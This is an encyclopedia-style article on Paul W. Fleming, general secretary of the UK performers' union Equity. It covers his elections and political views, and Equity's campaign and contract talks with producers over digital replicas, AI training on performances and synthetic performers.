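# Paul W. Fleming, General Secretary of Equity, and the Union's Campaign on Generative AI

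## From union organiser to general secretary

Paul W. Fleming (born 1988) is a British trade unionist who has led Equity, the UK union for performers and other workers in the performing arts and entertainment, since October 2020. Members elected him that July and re-elected him in May 2025 for a term that runs to 2030. Under Fleming, Equity has campaigned for limits on generative AI, software that learns from existing recordings and images and can produce new voices, faces and performances. The union wants these limits both in its contracts with producers and in the law.

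### Equity and its agreements

A group of performers in London's West End founded Equity in 1930. It has no organisational tie to the US union Actors' Equity. Actors are the largest group of members, but stage managers, directors, designers, choreographers, dancers and stunt performers also belong. Fleming has said that variety artists, who include clowns, club singers and fire eaters, make up a fifth of the membership.

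Fleming put Equity's membership at 50,000 in *Equity's Paul W Fleming*, his interview with Rodgers for the parliamentary magazine The House in about June 2025. He said this made Equity the biggest union in the culture sector and the twelfth biggest in the country. He added that the ranking reflected other unions' failure to recruit as much as Equity's success. The union calls 50,000 a record, though growth has been modest. Fleming had written of 48,000 members in the summer of 2020, and the union's statutory return for the end of 2024 listed 48,606.

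Most of these people are freelances who move from one short engagement to the next, and Fleming puts their average income from the industry at £15,000 a year. Few can bargain alone, so the union's main tool is the collective agreement, a contract with an employer or a producers' association that sets minimum pay and conditions for everyone engaged under it. A typical agreement covers fees, hours and holidays, and often further payments when a recording keeps earning money. A performer with a good agent can still ask for more. Fleming told Rodgers that 95% of television and film work falls under an Equity agreement, and that on average 75% of the people in Equity's workplaces are members.

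When an agreement expires or becomes outdated, the union submits a claim and bargains again. Its bargaining power depends on whether producers need the agreement. AAPTLE (2020), a forum of professional associations in theatre and live events, minuted a long question session with Fleming in September 2020 in which this problem came up repeatedly. His cautionary example was the agreement with the Independent Theatre Council, which represents smaller companies. In 2006 the council had argued that more companies would sign up if many of the binding terms moved into an advisory handbook. Fleming said that by 2011 the agreement was much weaker and fewer than 100 companies a year were registering to use it. He said the union had since won back about 60% of the terms moved into the handbook.

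He was more willing to compromise on commercial touring, where Equity had just accepted temporary pandemic terms that let producers take weeks out of a tour. Freelancers at the meeting suspected that the union was undermining its own position. Fleming answered that it could not insist on terms that stopped shows from opening or pushed producers off union contracts, and that accepting short-term losses could win permanent gains such as a five-day rehearsal week. He conceded that the touring terms had gone to workplace deputies and committees but not to a vote of the membership, and said that members would vote on later variations.

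The general secretary is the union's chief officer, who heads its staff, leads its negotiations and speaks for it in public. An elected Council and the union's conference set policy. The members elect the general secretary, which is unusual for the head of a large organisation. UK law requires a postal ballot of all members at least every five years, with an independent scrutineer to certify the result.

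### Learning the trade

Fleming has never worked as a performer. He read philosophy, politics and economics at Mansfield College, Oxford, then worked for the New Jersey Democratic Party, where he became acting press secretary. Back in Britain, he was an organiser in South Yorkshire for Community, a Labour-affiliated union. He joined Equity's staff in 2011.

The first deal he handled there was one he had inherited at a London theatre. He told Rodgers that it doubled some very low wages and added holiday pay, National Insurance and overtime. The performers told him it was awful. He thought they were objectively right, but he also reckoned the package was more than 300% better than what they had before, and he had not expected them to blame the union rather than the employer for the shortfall. He went to the pub opposite and cried until the barman bought him drinks.

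He eventually concluded from this that most working people need persuading that they are artists, whereas Equity's members, he said, "take a lot of convincing they're workers". He blames the industry, which he says has spent centuries teaching performers that poverty and a bohemian life make for better art, and so keeps them from acting collectively. He believes instead that stable, dignified work makes people better artists.

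This story has been shaped by more than a decade of hindsight, and it cannot establish why those performers were angry. After a large rise from almost nothing, they may simply have noticed that they were still badly paid. But the idea recurs in what Fleming has said about the union since. *For Bread and Roses* (Fleming, 2020), written when he won the leadership, describes a debate as old as Equity over whether it is a professional association or a trade union, and argues firmly that it is a trade union.

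From 2011 to 2019 Fleming looked after commercial touring theatre. By his figures, pay there rose 52% in those eight years, and the share of the workforce in the union rose from 46% to 75%. Joining is voluntary, so the rise in membership, if his figures are right, is better evidence that performers can come to think of themselves as workers than the pub story is. He then became organiser for the Central London theatres, including the West End, the National Theatre and other large subsidised houses.

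One of the deals he was proudest of was for National Theatre Live, which shows stage productions in cinemas. It gave stage managers a protected 1% royalty, paid from the producer's share rather than the performers'. So he was familiar with the issue of payment for later use of recorded performances well before AI made it urgent.

### The elections of 2020 and 2025

Christine Payne, general secretary since 2005 and the first woman in the post, was due to retire in 2020. In the weeks before the pandemic closed the theatres, the Council nominated Fleming to succeed her. His opponent was Simon Curtis, a singer who had become a full-time regional organiser for the union. Curtis drew support from activists in Wales and the South West and from the singers' committee.

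The Socialist Party's *Equity union general secretary election*, which urged a vote for Fleming, quotes Curtis as saying at hustings that his priorities were "evolution, not revolution". Fleming's more detailed manifesto called for workers and licence-fee payers to own the BBC as a co-operative, for local artists and audiences to control arts funding, and for a universal basic income. But he insisted that he would be an industrial general secretary first, one who put pay and hours ahead of political campaigns.

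He won with 69% of the vote. Salisbury (2020), in *Southwark councillor becomes head of actors’ union*, quoted his promise to be radical and pragmatic and to listen. Fleming took over from Payne that October, a difficult time for the industry. Stone's *‘Coronavirus has highlighted deep-seated problems in the arts industry’* cited union figures showing that 40% of members could not get any government pandemic support and more than a fifth were applying for universal credit, the main state benefit. The AAPTLE minutes also record a threat from the Society of London Theatre, the West End producers' body, to end its agreements with Equity unless the union made concessions. Fleming said the union did not concede, but for a while he had feared inheriting a union with "no members, no money, and no collective agreements".

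The agreements survived. In December 2022 members approved a new rulebook and a reformed conference, with 76% in favour. In *We can look to Equity for inspiration*, Fleming called the vote the best-attended referendum in over a decade. In 2023 a campaign in the West End won the full 17% pay rise it had sought.

Fleming stood again in 2025 and beat the stunt performer Riky Ash by 81% to 19%. Turnout was 12.4% in the postal ballot, which the firm UK Engage ran from 24 March to 2 May, according to the union's statement in BroadwayWorld's *Equity Re-Elects Paul W Fleming As General Secretary* (2025). In the statement, Fleming named AI first among the challenges ahead and said members had chosen a fighting union over "a meek professional association retreating in on itself".

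That is the winner's description of the contest, and it fits the 2020 race poorly because Curtis had spent eight years as a union organiser too.

Few members voted in either election. Turnout was 16% in 2020 and Fleming won 69% of the vote, so about 11% of all members voted for him. In 2025, about 10% did. Based on his own membership figures, he received roughly 5,300 votes in 2020 and 5,000 in 2025. His share of the vote still rose by twelve points because the number of votes against him fell by about half.

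Low turnout is normal in these elections. Mortimer's *Unite confirms Sharon Graham as victor in leadership election* reported turnout of around 10% in 2021 at Unite, one of the country's largest unions. LabourList's *Andrea Egan defeats Christina McAnea in Unison general secretary election* (2025) gives 7% for Unison, the largest, and the scrutineers in NASUWT's *Report of Voting* (2025) certified 4.7% at that teachers' union. At the high end, LabourList's *FBU general secretary election* (2025) reported 29% at the Fire Brigades Union. Multiplying turnout by the winner's share of the vote gives the proportion of eligible members who voted for the winner, which can be compared across unions.

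| Election | Turnout | Winner's share of votes | Winner's share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity, July 2020 | 16% | 69% | 11% |
| Unite, August 2021 | about 10% | 38% | about 4% |
| Fire Brigades Union, January 2025 | 29% | 60% | 17% |
| Equity, May 2025 | 12.4% | 81% | 10% |
| NASUWT, July 2025 | 4.7% | 63% | 3% |
| Unison, December 2025 | 7% | 60% | 4% |

By this measure Fleming's mandate is stronger than those of the leaders of three much bigger unions, but weaker than that of the firefighters' leader. The members who take an interest in how Equity is run plainly want him to run it. The other seven-eighths may be content, indifferent or barely aware of the election, and a count of returned ballots doesn't show which. A producer can learn even less from it about whether film and television actors would refuse work if Fleming asked them to, so the union has to ask them directly.

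### Labour, the TUC and a political fund

Equity belongs to the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, but is not affiliated to the Labour Party. About eleven British unions are affiliated, and they pay fees in return for a say in the party's decisions. Because Equity is not one of them, it had no part in nominating candidates for Labour's deputy leader in September 2025.

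Fleming wants Equity to remain without formal ties to Labour, although he is a party member and was chairing his local branch in 2025. He told Rodgers that such ties are "bad for the party, and bad for the union". He traces this view to his time at Community, where he remembers being told to run industrial action in a council that Labour did not control, but not in the Labour-run council next door.

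Fleming also has experience on the employer's side. He won a seat for Labour on Southwark council in south London in 2014 and was still a councillor when he won the Equity election. He then gave up the Labour whip, leaving the party's group on the council, because he was about to lead a union not affiliated to Labour. The Socialist Party was otherwise friendly to him but found fault with his council record. Fleming said he had opposed every cuts budget inside the Labour group, but the party thought this counted for little if he had then voted for those budgets in the council chamber. He has since said he was glad to have been a councillor mainly for the chance to give it up, and that a union official has far more influence than an elected politician.

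Fleming still thinks unions should engage in politics. In Tribune's *Trade Unionism Is Always Political* (2021), he called the line between industrial and political work false, since better theatre pay depends partly on public subsidy and wider bargaining rights depend on Parliament. He used Equity's own history as a warning. In the early 1970s the union registered under the Heath government's Industrial Relations Act, against TUC policy, and the TUC expelled it. Gerald Croasdell, then general secretary, had advised registering to keep Equity out of party politics. Fleming blames that timidity for twenty years of infighting, a collapse in membership and the loss of the agreement covering television commercials.

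He probably blames too much of the union's loss of members on one decision. For decades Equity had run a closed shop, under which most acting jobs were open only to its members, until the Thatcher government's laws ended it in the 1980s. The union would have lost a great many members from that change alone, whatever its standing with the TUC.

Fleming's alternative to affiliation is a political fund. UK law lets a union spend money on parties and candidates only from a separate fund that its members have approved in a ballot, and Equity has never had such a fund. He would use it to sponsor individual candidates "of different parties and indeed no party", mostly in local government, where he expects the spending to benefit members most.

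Equity's 2026 conference voted to begin the process of setting one up, according to the *Trade Unionists for a New Party campaign progress report* (2026) from the Trade Unionist and Socialist Coalition (TUSC). TUSC wants unions to help build a new party to Labour's left and presents the vote as a step towards that. Fleming's stated plan is much more modest. The local side of it has moved faster. *Equity launches network of local councillors to support arts and entertainment* (Jarvis, 2026) reported dozens of councillors at the network's launch at the Green Party's conference in October.

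Fleming has been blunt about Labour in government, and he has changed his mind. At the 2025 TUC Congress he called ministers under Keir Starmer "deeply unpopular" and "broadly incompetent", and Jarvis took the headline *They're deeply unpopular, they're broadly incompetent and nobody likes them* from his remarks. When Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, Fleming sent congratulations and a list of work to be done, which Morning Star printed in *Artists want 'meaningful changes' on worker rights, Equity tells Burnham administration*. The list covered the BBC's charter, arts funding, workers' rights, sector-wide bargaining and the regulation of AI.

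By September, Fleming considered Andy Burnham's government "markedly more competent" than Keir Starmer's, he told Jarvis (2026). He was judging its first two months, and mostly its political handling. On policy, he was still waiting for a large economic measure in the budget and for the single legal status for all workers that Labour had promised in 2024.

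## What Fleming argues about AI, and how it became a central issue

When Fleming took over at Equity in 2020, the union's most urgent problem was the pandemic. He told the Morning Star that the arts were in an "existential crisis", referring to closed theatres and members without income. Eighteen months later the union had a campaign on AI, and voice artists were the members most worried about the technology.

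### From a survey to the top of the list

Equity's *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2022), the report that launched the campaign that April, drew on 430 responses to a survey of performing arts workers the previous winter. It found that 36% of respondents had seen job listings that involved AI, as had 61% of audio artists, who record work such as audiobooks and commercials. Overall, 65% of respondents thought AI threatened jobs in the performing arts, as did 93% of audio artists. Respondents also wanted new laws, with 94% supporting rules on deepfakes (realistic forgeries of real people) and 93% supporting legal protection against AI reproducing a performance without the performer's consent.

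Only 18% of respondents, about 77 people, had done any work involving AI. Of these, 79% felt they had not fully understood their rights before signing the contract, so the report's most alarming figure rests on about 60 people. Respondents also chose to take part and made up less than 1% of the membership, so the survey is a poor guide to how common AI work was. The respondents' stories are more useful. One performer signed a non-disclosure agreement with a large production company, then had a 3D body scan that nobody properly explained, and later found out that the company could reuse the scan well beyond the film.

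The union wanted the government to close a gap in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. The Act lets performers control recordings of their performances and copies of those recordings. The union argued that an AI system that generates a new imitation makes neither a recording nor a copy, so the Act does not protect the performer. Equity also asked for image rights with a public register like Guernsey's, for the UK to implement the 2012 Beijing Treaty on performers' rights in film and television, and for research into AI's effects on the industry. The union promised to seek agreements with AI companies and to write consent and payment into its existing film, television and radio agreements. It wanted consent and payment to apply to old recordings too, including those of dead performers.

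Equity accepted that AI could benefit its members by letting performers appear in several productions at once and earn more, and by opening more work to deaf and disabled members. In its launch statement, the union said the effect on the industry could be "hugely positive" (BroadwayWorld, *Equity Launches Campaign Against AI*, 2022). Fleming was harsher, and the technology news site DIGIT quoted him accusing bosses of replacing skilled professionals with AI to increase their profits. In October 2022 he gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry, *A creative future* (2022), and six days later the Morning Star published his article about fraudulent use of performers' work.

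In July 2023 SAG-AFTRA, the US screen actors' union, went on strike over pay and AI. UK law barred Equity from joining the strike, and Screen Daily reported that the union had advised members on Equity contracts to keep working. Members held a rally in London instead. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2023), the actor Brian Cox told the crowd about a friend on a supporting artist's contract. Cox said the makers of a TV show had told his friend that they would keep his image and do what they liked with it. With Equity's own talks with producers approaching, Fleming told Screen Daily that the union was "strike-ready" for the first time in a generation.

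Two months later, in *The SAG-AFTRA strikes show that UK creatives need stronger workers’ rights*, Fleming wrote about the strike without mentioning AI. He discussed low pay, restrictive labour law and the way universal credit treats the self-employed, but he did promise that Equity's demands would be "broadly identical" to the American ones. He had already written about AI, so he probably left it out because he thought a trade union congress, with a Labour government in prospect, could do more about the right to bargain than about AI.

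AI became much more prominent once the union was bargaining over it. In February 2025 Equity sent an open letter to the BBC, Disney, ITV and Pact, the film and television producers' trade body. Deadline's *UK Actors Union Threatens Court Action To BBC, ITV, Disney & Pact* (2025) reported that Equity threatened in the letter to go to court if anyone breached members' rights in training AI models. By his re-election that May, Fleming was putting AI first among the challenges ahead.

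### One name for several technologies

Fleming told Rodgers in 2025 that AI in the industry "cannot and should not be stopped. It should be regulated." He called "AI" itself "a marketing term which covers a multitude of sins". A contract clause about "AI" in general might cover a copied face, a borrowed pair of hands and a database of old recordings, and the performer's position differs in each case. Fleming therefore wanted Equity's agreements to have separate terms for each technology.

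He overstated the case when he said that no agreement in the world did this yet. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract already had different rules for replicas made with the performer's participation, replicas built from existing material, and wholly artificial performers. Its weak point was training, because critics said it did not stop companies from using performances to develop AI tools.

A digital replica is a copy of the voice or likeness of a real, identifiable performer. In film and television it often starts with a digital scan, a detailed recording of the face or body made on set. The performer gets a fee for the session, but may get nothing more unless the contract provides for it. In *This isn't innovation, it's exploitation*, an article for the TUC's 2025 congress, Fleming warned of studios that pay once for a scan and then use it forever. He called this "an act of dispossession". Famous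 performers or their heirs will at least notice a copy. When *Rogue One* (2016) recreated the late Peter Cushing, Equity worked with his estate to make sure that Lucasfilm paid. The extra in Brian Cox's story would be less likely to find out, because few viewers look closely at a face in a crowd.

A producer can also scan one part of a performer, such as the hands, and use it to build a generic character. The performer again gets no ongoing payment, and this time may never find out, since nothing on screen identifies them. A rule that protected only recognisable likenesses would miss this use completely, so the contract has to settle the terms before the scan. Fleming's warning comes from video games, where he said that no title was on a collective agreement and nobody received ongoing payments for their voice or likeness. (He presumably meant in Britain, as SAG-AFTRA has long had a contract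 with large games companies.)

AI training does not require the performer to be present. Developers feed recordings into a system until it can generate similar material, and they collect many of those recordings by scraping, or automatically copying them from the internet. Anyone with work online may be in the data. They don't get even a day's fee, and they can rarely prove that their work was used, because the output need not resemble any one performer. Fleming describes performers' work as "bunged into a machine" without their knowledge, and he believes that developers broke the law. Producers hold archives of performances and scans that could also be used for training. The Canary reported that training was the part of Equity's claim on which Pact had not given adequate assurances.

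A synthetic performer is an artificial performer that does not copy any single identifiable person. The best known is Tilly Norwood. Its creator, the Dutch actress and producer Eline van der Velden, suggested in September 2025 that a talent agency might sign it within months. No human performer receives a fee when such a character is used, and outsiders cannot see whose work went into making it. According to TheWrap's *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Rejected by More Acting Unions*, Equity was supporting a member who believed the character used her image and performance without her permission. Equity called for a system of transparency, consent and payment. SAG-AFTRA went further and opposed replacing human performers with synthetic ones at all. Van der Velden described the character as "experimentation, not substitution" in a post quoted in Bloomberg's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From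 Actors Union* (2025).

Fleming's own reaction, in remarks to Sky News that the entertainment site mxdwn repeated, was closer to SAG-AFTRA's than to his union's statement. He said a computer program had created something disconnected from the craft of acting and from "the soul of a human being". That objection would remain even if everyone whose work went into Tilly Norwood had agreed to it and been paid, which would largely resolve Equity's official objection.

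### The voice in the radio advert

Fleming gave Rodgers an example from radio. Members had told the union that they took a job voicing one advert and then heard themselves in a whole series.

The artist leaves a clean recording at the studio, and someone uses it to build a voice clone that reads new scripts. Suppose the job paid £250 and the advertiser used the clone to make nine more adverts. The artist would have earned £2,500 from ten bookings, but receives only £250. They also lose the chance to refuse to advertise a product they dislike, or one whose rival might have hired them.

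Under Fleming's approach, the contract would have to specify whether anyone may train a system on the recording and what the artist earns each time the replica is used. The artist in his example found out about the replica only by hearing the adverts. If the producer had blended several voices into a new one, the artists might never have known.

Fleming gave no names and cited no contracts, but other accounts resemble his. One respondent to the 2022 survey said an AI company had asked for 30 minutes of audio in various narration styles at an audition. The respondent suspected that the company meant to use the recordings without paying. The union's 2022 report also cited Bev Standing, a Canadian voice actor who sued TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, alleging that recordings she had made for a translation project had become a voice feature in the app.

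Fleming's claim about scale is much weaker. He estimated that more than 30% of radio adverts were already AI-generated, but he gave no source and there seems to be no published count to support it, so the figure is best treated as a guess. *Audio Gets Smarter* (2025), a podcast episode from Radiocentre, the trade body for commercial radio, discusses voice cloning, but its summary gives no figure. RadioToday's *AI can now voice a radio ad in seconds* (2026) reports that one company licenses synthetic voices at $100 a month each for unlimited use. That price gives advertisers a reason to switch, but does not show how many have. Radiocentre's clearance team reviews tens of thousands of advertising scripts a year, but a script does not show whether a person or an AI will read it. It is also unclear whether Fleming was counting only adverts with artificial voices or also those with AI-written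 scripts or music.

### Low pay and the case for licensing

The evidence on pay is better. Fleming's average of £15,000 a year covers income from the industry across all of Equity's trades. For *Behind the Scenes*, Ehlinger, Thomas and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,469 members of the British Equity Collecting Society, which collects royalties for screen performers and commissioned the work. Respondents' median annual earnings were well below the national minimum wage, according to the University of Glasgow's *Audiovisual performers under threat from AI and low earning* (2024), which also warned that performers risked losing work to AI. The survey covers only screen performers and reports a median rather than an average, but it supports Fleming's view that the workforce is poorly paid.

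Low pay matters to Fleming's argument about AI because people who earn so little are in a bad position to refuse a day's work when the contract includes a scan. AI did not cause the low pay. Fleming was already quoting an average of £15,270 in his 2023 article, which did not mention AI.

AI could also bring financial benefits. A performer who licenses a replica could earn money without turning up. *Equity releases AI toolkit for performers*, from the law firm Lewis Silkin, raises the possibility of "passive income" and cites the musician Grimes, who offered to split royalties with anyone who made songs using an AI version of her voice. Producers would save money too. Queen Mary University of London's *Equity map*, an outline of AI's effects on the union's trades, lists easier reshoots and virtual costume fittings among the gains. In radio, an executive at the broadcaster Bauer told The Media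 Leader that AI voiceovers would make advertising affordable for small and medium-sized brands. Some of those firms might never have hired a voice artist, so even if Fleming's 30% figure were right, it would not mean that 30% of the jobs had gone.

Fleming does not object to licensing in principle. Under his formula of transparency, consent and remuneration, performers know how a producer will use their work, can refuse, and are paid if they agree, which is roughly what a fair licence would provide. In 2023 Equity was already preparing a template contract for voice artists who chose to let a company clone their performances.

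It is harder to say who would earn enough from a licence to replace the work they lost, but licensing will probably help well-known performers far more than the people on £15,000 whom Fleming has in mind. The Queen Mary map includes famous actors licensing their likenesses for projects they cannot attend, and it lists fewer roles for supporting artists among the threats. One respondent to Equity's 2022 survey expected AI to hollow out the middle tier of audio artists, good working professionals without a public profile. At the RadioToday price, an advertiser can rent an anonymous voice for $1,200 a year, and so has little reason to pay much more for another unknown one.

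### From theft to bargaining power

In late 2025 Fleming mostly talked about theft. His article for the TUC congress accused technology companies of stealing performers' work on an "industrial scale" and called AI "a new mode of ownership". He argued that performers' work is part of what AI companies need to make their product, so companies that take it without permission gain control over the industry as well as free material. The article asks for payment, but ends by declaring that performers' bodies, voices and identities are "not for sale". That December, after film and television members said in an indicative ballot that they were prepared to refuse scans, he told LBC that AI was "a generation-defining challenge". Early in 2026, in The Stage's *On the brink*, he was still accusing technology companies of "flagrant breaches" of creatives' rights.

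Fleming said more about remedies at the union's conference in May. Morning Star's *Tax reliefs for AI companies with union agreements ‘potentially transformative’* (2026) reports that he praised ministers for treating Equity as the expert and was confident that they meant to introduce personality rights, which would give people legal control over their likeness and voice. But he pointed out that data protection law works through individual claims, and that unions had no "collective tool" to stop AI products destroying their members' livelihoods. He suggested that tax reliefs, like those for video games, should go only to companies that used a union agreement. He also thought that better union access to workplaces would achieve more than technically complex AI laws.

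This was closer to his 2023 article than to his speeches about theft, and it fit his promise to put industrial work first. Union members were still angry, however. At the same conference, the member who moved a motion on digital replicas called their unauthorised use "theft", and delegates passed the motion unanimously.

Fleming's demands grew again when US performers secured new AI terms in 2026. Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries* quotes him calling the result "a clear global minimum standard". Along with scanning, consent, data security and pay, he listed a commitment to favour human performances, which is not among his three principles. A producer could obtain consent for every replica, pay for each one and still hire fewer actors, so Equity would have to bargain over jobs as well as rights.

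## Bargaining with film and television producers

Equity's best chance to get these demands into a contract was the agreement with Pact that covers actors, stunt performers, singers and dancers in film and television. The two sides had last negotiated it in 2021, and it contained nothing on AI.

### Eighteen months of talks

Talks on new terms began around mid-2024. Equity's claim also covered pay, royalties and self-tapes (auditions that performers record themselves). Fleming was preparing members for a dispute and used the phrase "industrial action ready" in a May 2025 speech.

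By that December, the dispute over AI had narrowed to training. Equity reported "significant progress" on digital replicas and synthetic performers, according to Televisual's *Equity to ballot members on AI protections*. But Pact would not agree to a rule Equity wanted, barring producers, content owners and third parties from training AI systems on performances or scans without the performer's informed consent.

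Pact's spokesperson explained the disagreement by separating outputs from inputs. Outputs are what the audience sees, such as an actor made younger in the edit or a digital replica. The spokesperson said these were "not in dispute at all", because the two sides had agreed how producers would get consent and pay where payment was due. Inputs are the data that companies collect for AI systems. Pact saw no problem with using such data to help a production, such as in lighting design or archiving. Using it to make new content was contentious, but the spokesperson said no Pact member was doing that or selling data for it. Equity wanted protection against future uses. Pact replied that nobody knew what those would be, so the two sides should keep talking as the technology developed.

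Pact reasonably worried that a broadly worded ban on training without consent could prohibit routine production tools that nobody objects to. But a narrower clause, limited to systems that generate new performances, would have restricted producers little if none of them planned to build or supply one. Waiting also favours the producers, because footage shot in 2026 will still be in the archive in 2030, and performers have far more power to set conditions on its use before the shoot than years afterwards.

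### The December ballot

Equity then held an indicative ballot from 4 to 18 December 2025, asking film and television members whether they would take action. The ballot covered those who had worked under the Pact agreement since 2021, a group the union had never balloted before. On the first day of the ballot, Pact's Rumney (2025) told producers in *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI* that the negotiations had been "constructive" overall.

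The ballot asked whether members were "prepared to refuse to be digitally scanned on set to secure AI protections". According to C21Media's *UK performers prepared to take industrial action over AI in landslide vote*, 99.6% said yes on a turnout of 75.1%. C21Media and IBC put the electorate at 7,732, while Screen Daily put it at 7,746. On either figure, about 5,800 people voted, and roughly three-quarters of everyone eligible said yes.

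The question was easy to say yes to because Equity recommended that answer and the vote committed nobody to anything. It also left out AI training, the main point in dispute, so a member who only wanted better terms for replicas would have voted the same way as one determined to keep performances out of AI systems.

Refusing to be scanned is a form of action short of a strike. Performers would still act, so filming could continue, and they would probably lose less money than in a walkout. Fleming asked why performers should agree to scanning at all if their employers could not promise to use the scans only with consent. But refusing would work mainly as a bargaining tactic, because developers can also train systems on ordinary footage, and performers who refuse scans still appear in plenty of it.

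The tactic would also affect some productions far more than others. A Pact spokesperson told Screen Daily that most productions do not scan their casts, but that some, such as those with special effects, had done so for years. Refusing scans would hardly affect a studio sitcom, but it could delay expensive scenes in an effects-heavy film. Britain makes many such films for the American companies that Fleming was trying to pressure. His statement, which Televisual's *Equity vote yes on possible AI strike* printed in full, called on "the US streamers" as well as Pact to back down.

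An indicative ballot gives no legal protection to members who act on it. To secure that protection, a union must hold a statutory ballot, with notice to the employers and an independent scrutineer. Without a statutory ballot, employers can ask a court to stop the action and sue the union for their losses. When Equity held its indicative ballot, the law required statutory ballots to be held by post, with a turnout of at least half of those entitled to vote and a majority of voters in favour. The Employment Rights Act 2025, which became law on the day the indicative ballot closed, includes a provision to abolish the turnout requirement.

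Half of 7,732 is 3,866, so the December turnout would have cleared that threshold by more than 1,900 votes. A statutory ballot would have been harder to organise because it has to cover the members whom the union expects to call on at particular employers, and film casts disperse after each production. Most of the people who voted in December were probably not about to be scanned. The postal requirement also posed a risk, because Equity's postal election for general secretary that year had a turnout of only 12.4%. Members with a direct stake in a dispute would probably vote in larger numbers than that, but the 75% turnout in December was not a reliable guide to turnout in a formal ballot.

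Fleming promised a statutory ballot if Pact refused to put the AI protections in the agreement. The British Film Commission, which encourages foreign productions to film in the UK, offered to help the two sides reach a deal.

### Pact's new offer and two agreements in June

Pact had until 19 January 2026 to improve its offer, and its negotiators sent new wording on AI late that day. The two sides met on 20 January and agreed to keep negotiating. In BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026), Fleming said the vote had "focused the minds of producers". He added that the offer did not cover everything the union wanted. If the final terms were not good enough, he was prepared to hold a statutory ballot on taking action on upcoming productions.

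The timing supports his account. He had described the talks as a stalemate after eighteen months, and the new wording arrived a month after the ballot result. But the two sides had already planned to resume talks in January, and the Commission was encouraging them to settle. The ballot probably led producers to make concessions sooner, though their final offer did not include a concession on Equity's main complaint.

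In April an Equity delegation went to Los Angeles, where it attended some of SAG-AFTRA's negotiations with the Hollywood studios and held separate meetings with producers covered by the Pact agreement. SAG-AFTRA members ratified the resulting contract on 4 June. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that 91.42% voted in favour, on a turnout of 19.25%.

Equity then declared that its members would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections", according to The Canary's *Equity congratulates SAG-AFTRA and says AI standards must become UK benchmark* (2026). In December Fleming had demanded terms that would "build on, not merely replicate" SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract, and Pact had replied that its offer already matched what performers had in other countries. The new US contract made that defence much weaker, because matching other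 countries now meant offering better terms. Fleming used the same argument on money, saying that producers who found American AI terms acceptable should also pay equivalent royalties wherever Equity's own terms were worse.

Equity had secured AI terms from a smaller group of producers that same week, when its members approved an agreement with Teledwyr Annibynnol Cymru (TAC), the trade body for independent television producers in Wales. The vote was unanimous, according to Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*. The agreement covers programmes commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C and runs until the end of 2027. It raised minimum fees by 7.5%, backdated to July 2025.

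Under the Welsh terms, producers need a performer's informed consent before they digitally recreate, reuse or exploit a voice, likeness or performance. Simon Curtis, whom Fleming had beaten in the 2020 election, presented the deal for Equity Wales. He said performers could not accept having their work "scraped, replicated and monetised" without knowledge, consent or payment. The agreement covers a small part of British television, but its wording is broad enough for a performer to argue that feeding a recording into an AI system reuses or exploits it, and so requires consent.

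### The November offer

Equity put Pact's three-year offer to almost 8,000 members on 16 November 2026 and recommended that they accept it. Fleming said it was the first time all featured artists and stunt performers could vote on these terms. The online ballot closed at noon on 30 November, but no result had been reported by early December. If members have accepted the offer, it will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

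The AI terms deal mainly with digital replicas. Equity's public summary gave few details of these terms, and most of what is known comes from the Guardian's reporting, which EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) summarised. A producer would need the performer's permission for each project and would have to pay when using the replica. Only people with a legitimate business need could access it.

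Requiring permission for each project would end the practice Fleming had warned about, in which performers are paid once for scans that can be used forever. A performer who agreed to a replica for one film would have to agree again before it appeared in a sequel. But a low-paid performer would not find it much easier to refuse the first time. The value of the payment term depends on the rate, which the reports do not include.

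Under the offer, producers also could not use a digital replica during a strike "in any circumstance where consent is ...", according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026). A studio with a good replica might otherwise finish a film without the striking actor. The protection would not cover uses that don't require consent, and it is unclear whether it would apply if performers refused scans but carried on working, which is the action members had said they were prepared to take.

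The agreement also includes a commitment to human performance. In Creamer (2026), *Equity secures AI protections for performers*, Fleming said the agreement would ensure that human work was "valued and prioritised across the industry". None of the reports explains how Equity would show that a producer had broken the commitment.

Equity told members that the offer contained no explicit protection against the use of performances to train AI systems, the Guardian reported. This protection was the main AI demand still outstanding when Equity called the December ballot, and the union was now recommending a deal without it. Deadline reported that the offer did not secure the deletion of replicas either, so a producer might keep an actor's replica long after the film was finished. The producer would need new permission to use it in another project, but the actor would have to trust the producer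 to store it safely.

Some performers may not benefit from the deal. It covers featured artists and stunt performers, so it would probably not cover Brian Cox's friend, who was on a supporting artist's contract.

Minimum fees would rise over the three years by 24.1% for films with budgets above £50 million, 13.5% for those between £30 million and £50 million, and 9% for television. The agreement would cover 10 years of television use instead of 15, so performers would receive secondary payments sooner.

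Members had to accept or reject the package as a whole. It also included at least 72 hours' notice for self-tapes, a commitment to cast disabled artists in disabled roles, and new procedures on bullying and sexual harassment. A member might have thought the AI terms weak and still voted yes for the money, so even a large majority in favour would be weak evidence of what members thought of the missing training clause.

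### Are these the best AI terms in the business?

Fleming told Creamer that Equity had achieved "the best AI provisions in the business". The table compares them with SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract, which he had made the minimum standard in June. Some gaps in the table may reflect missing detail, because the Pact terms are known mainly from press reports, whereas SAG-AFTRA has published its contract.

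| Issue | Pact offer, November 2026 | SAG-AFTRA contract, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas | Consent for each project and payment for use | Explicit protections for replicas made without a scan |
| Dubbing | No specific term reported | Consent before a replica dubs a performance into another language |
| Security | Access only for people with a legitimate business need | Protection against unauthorised access, use and copying, and controls on transfer |
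| Synthetic performers | Priority for human performance | Strong preference for human performance, with synthetic performers only for "significant additional value" |
| Strikes | No replica use where consent is required | No strikes over AI until 2030 |
| Training | No explicit protection | Not among the gains Equity listed |

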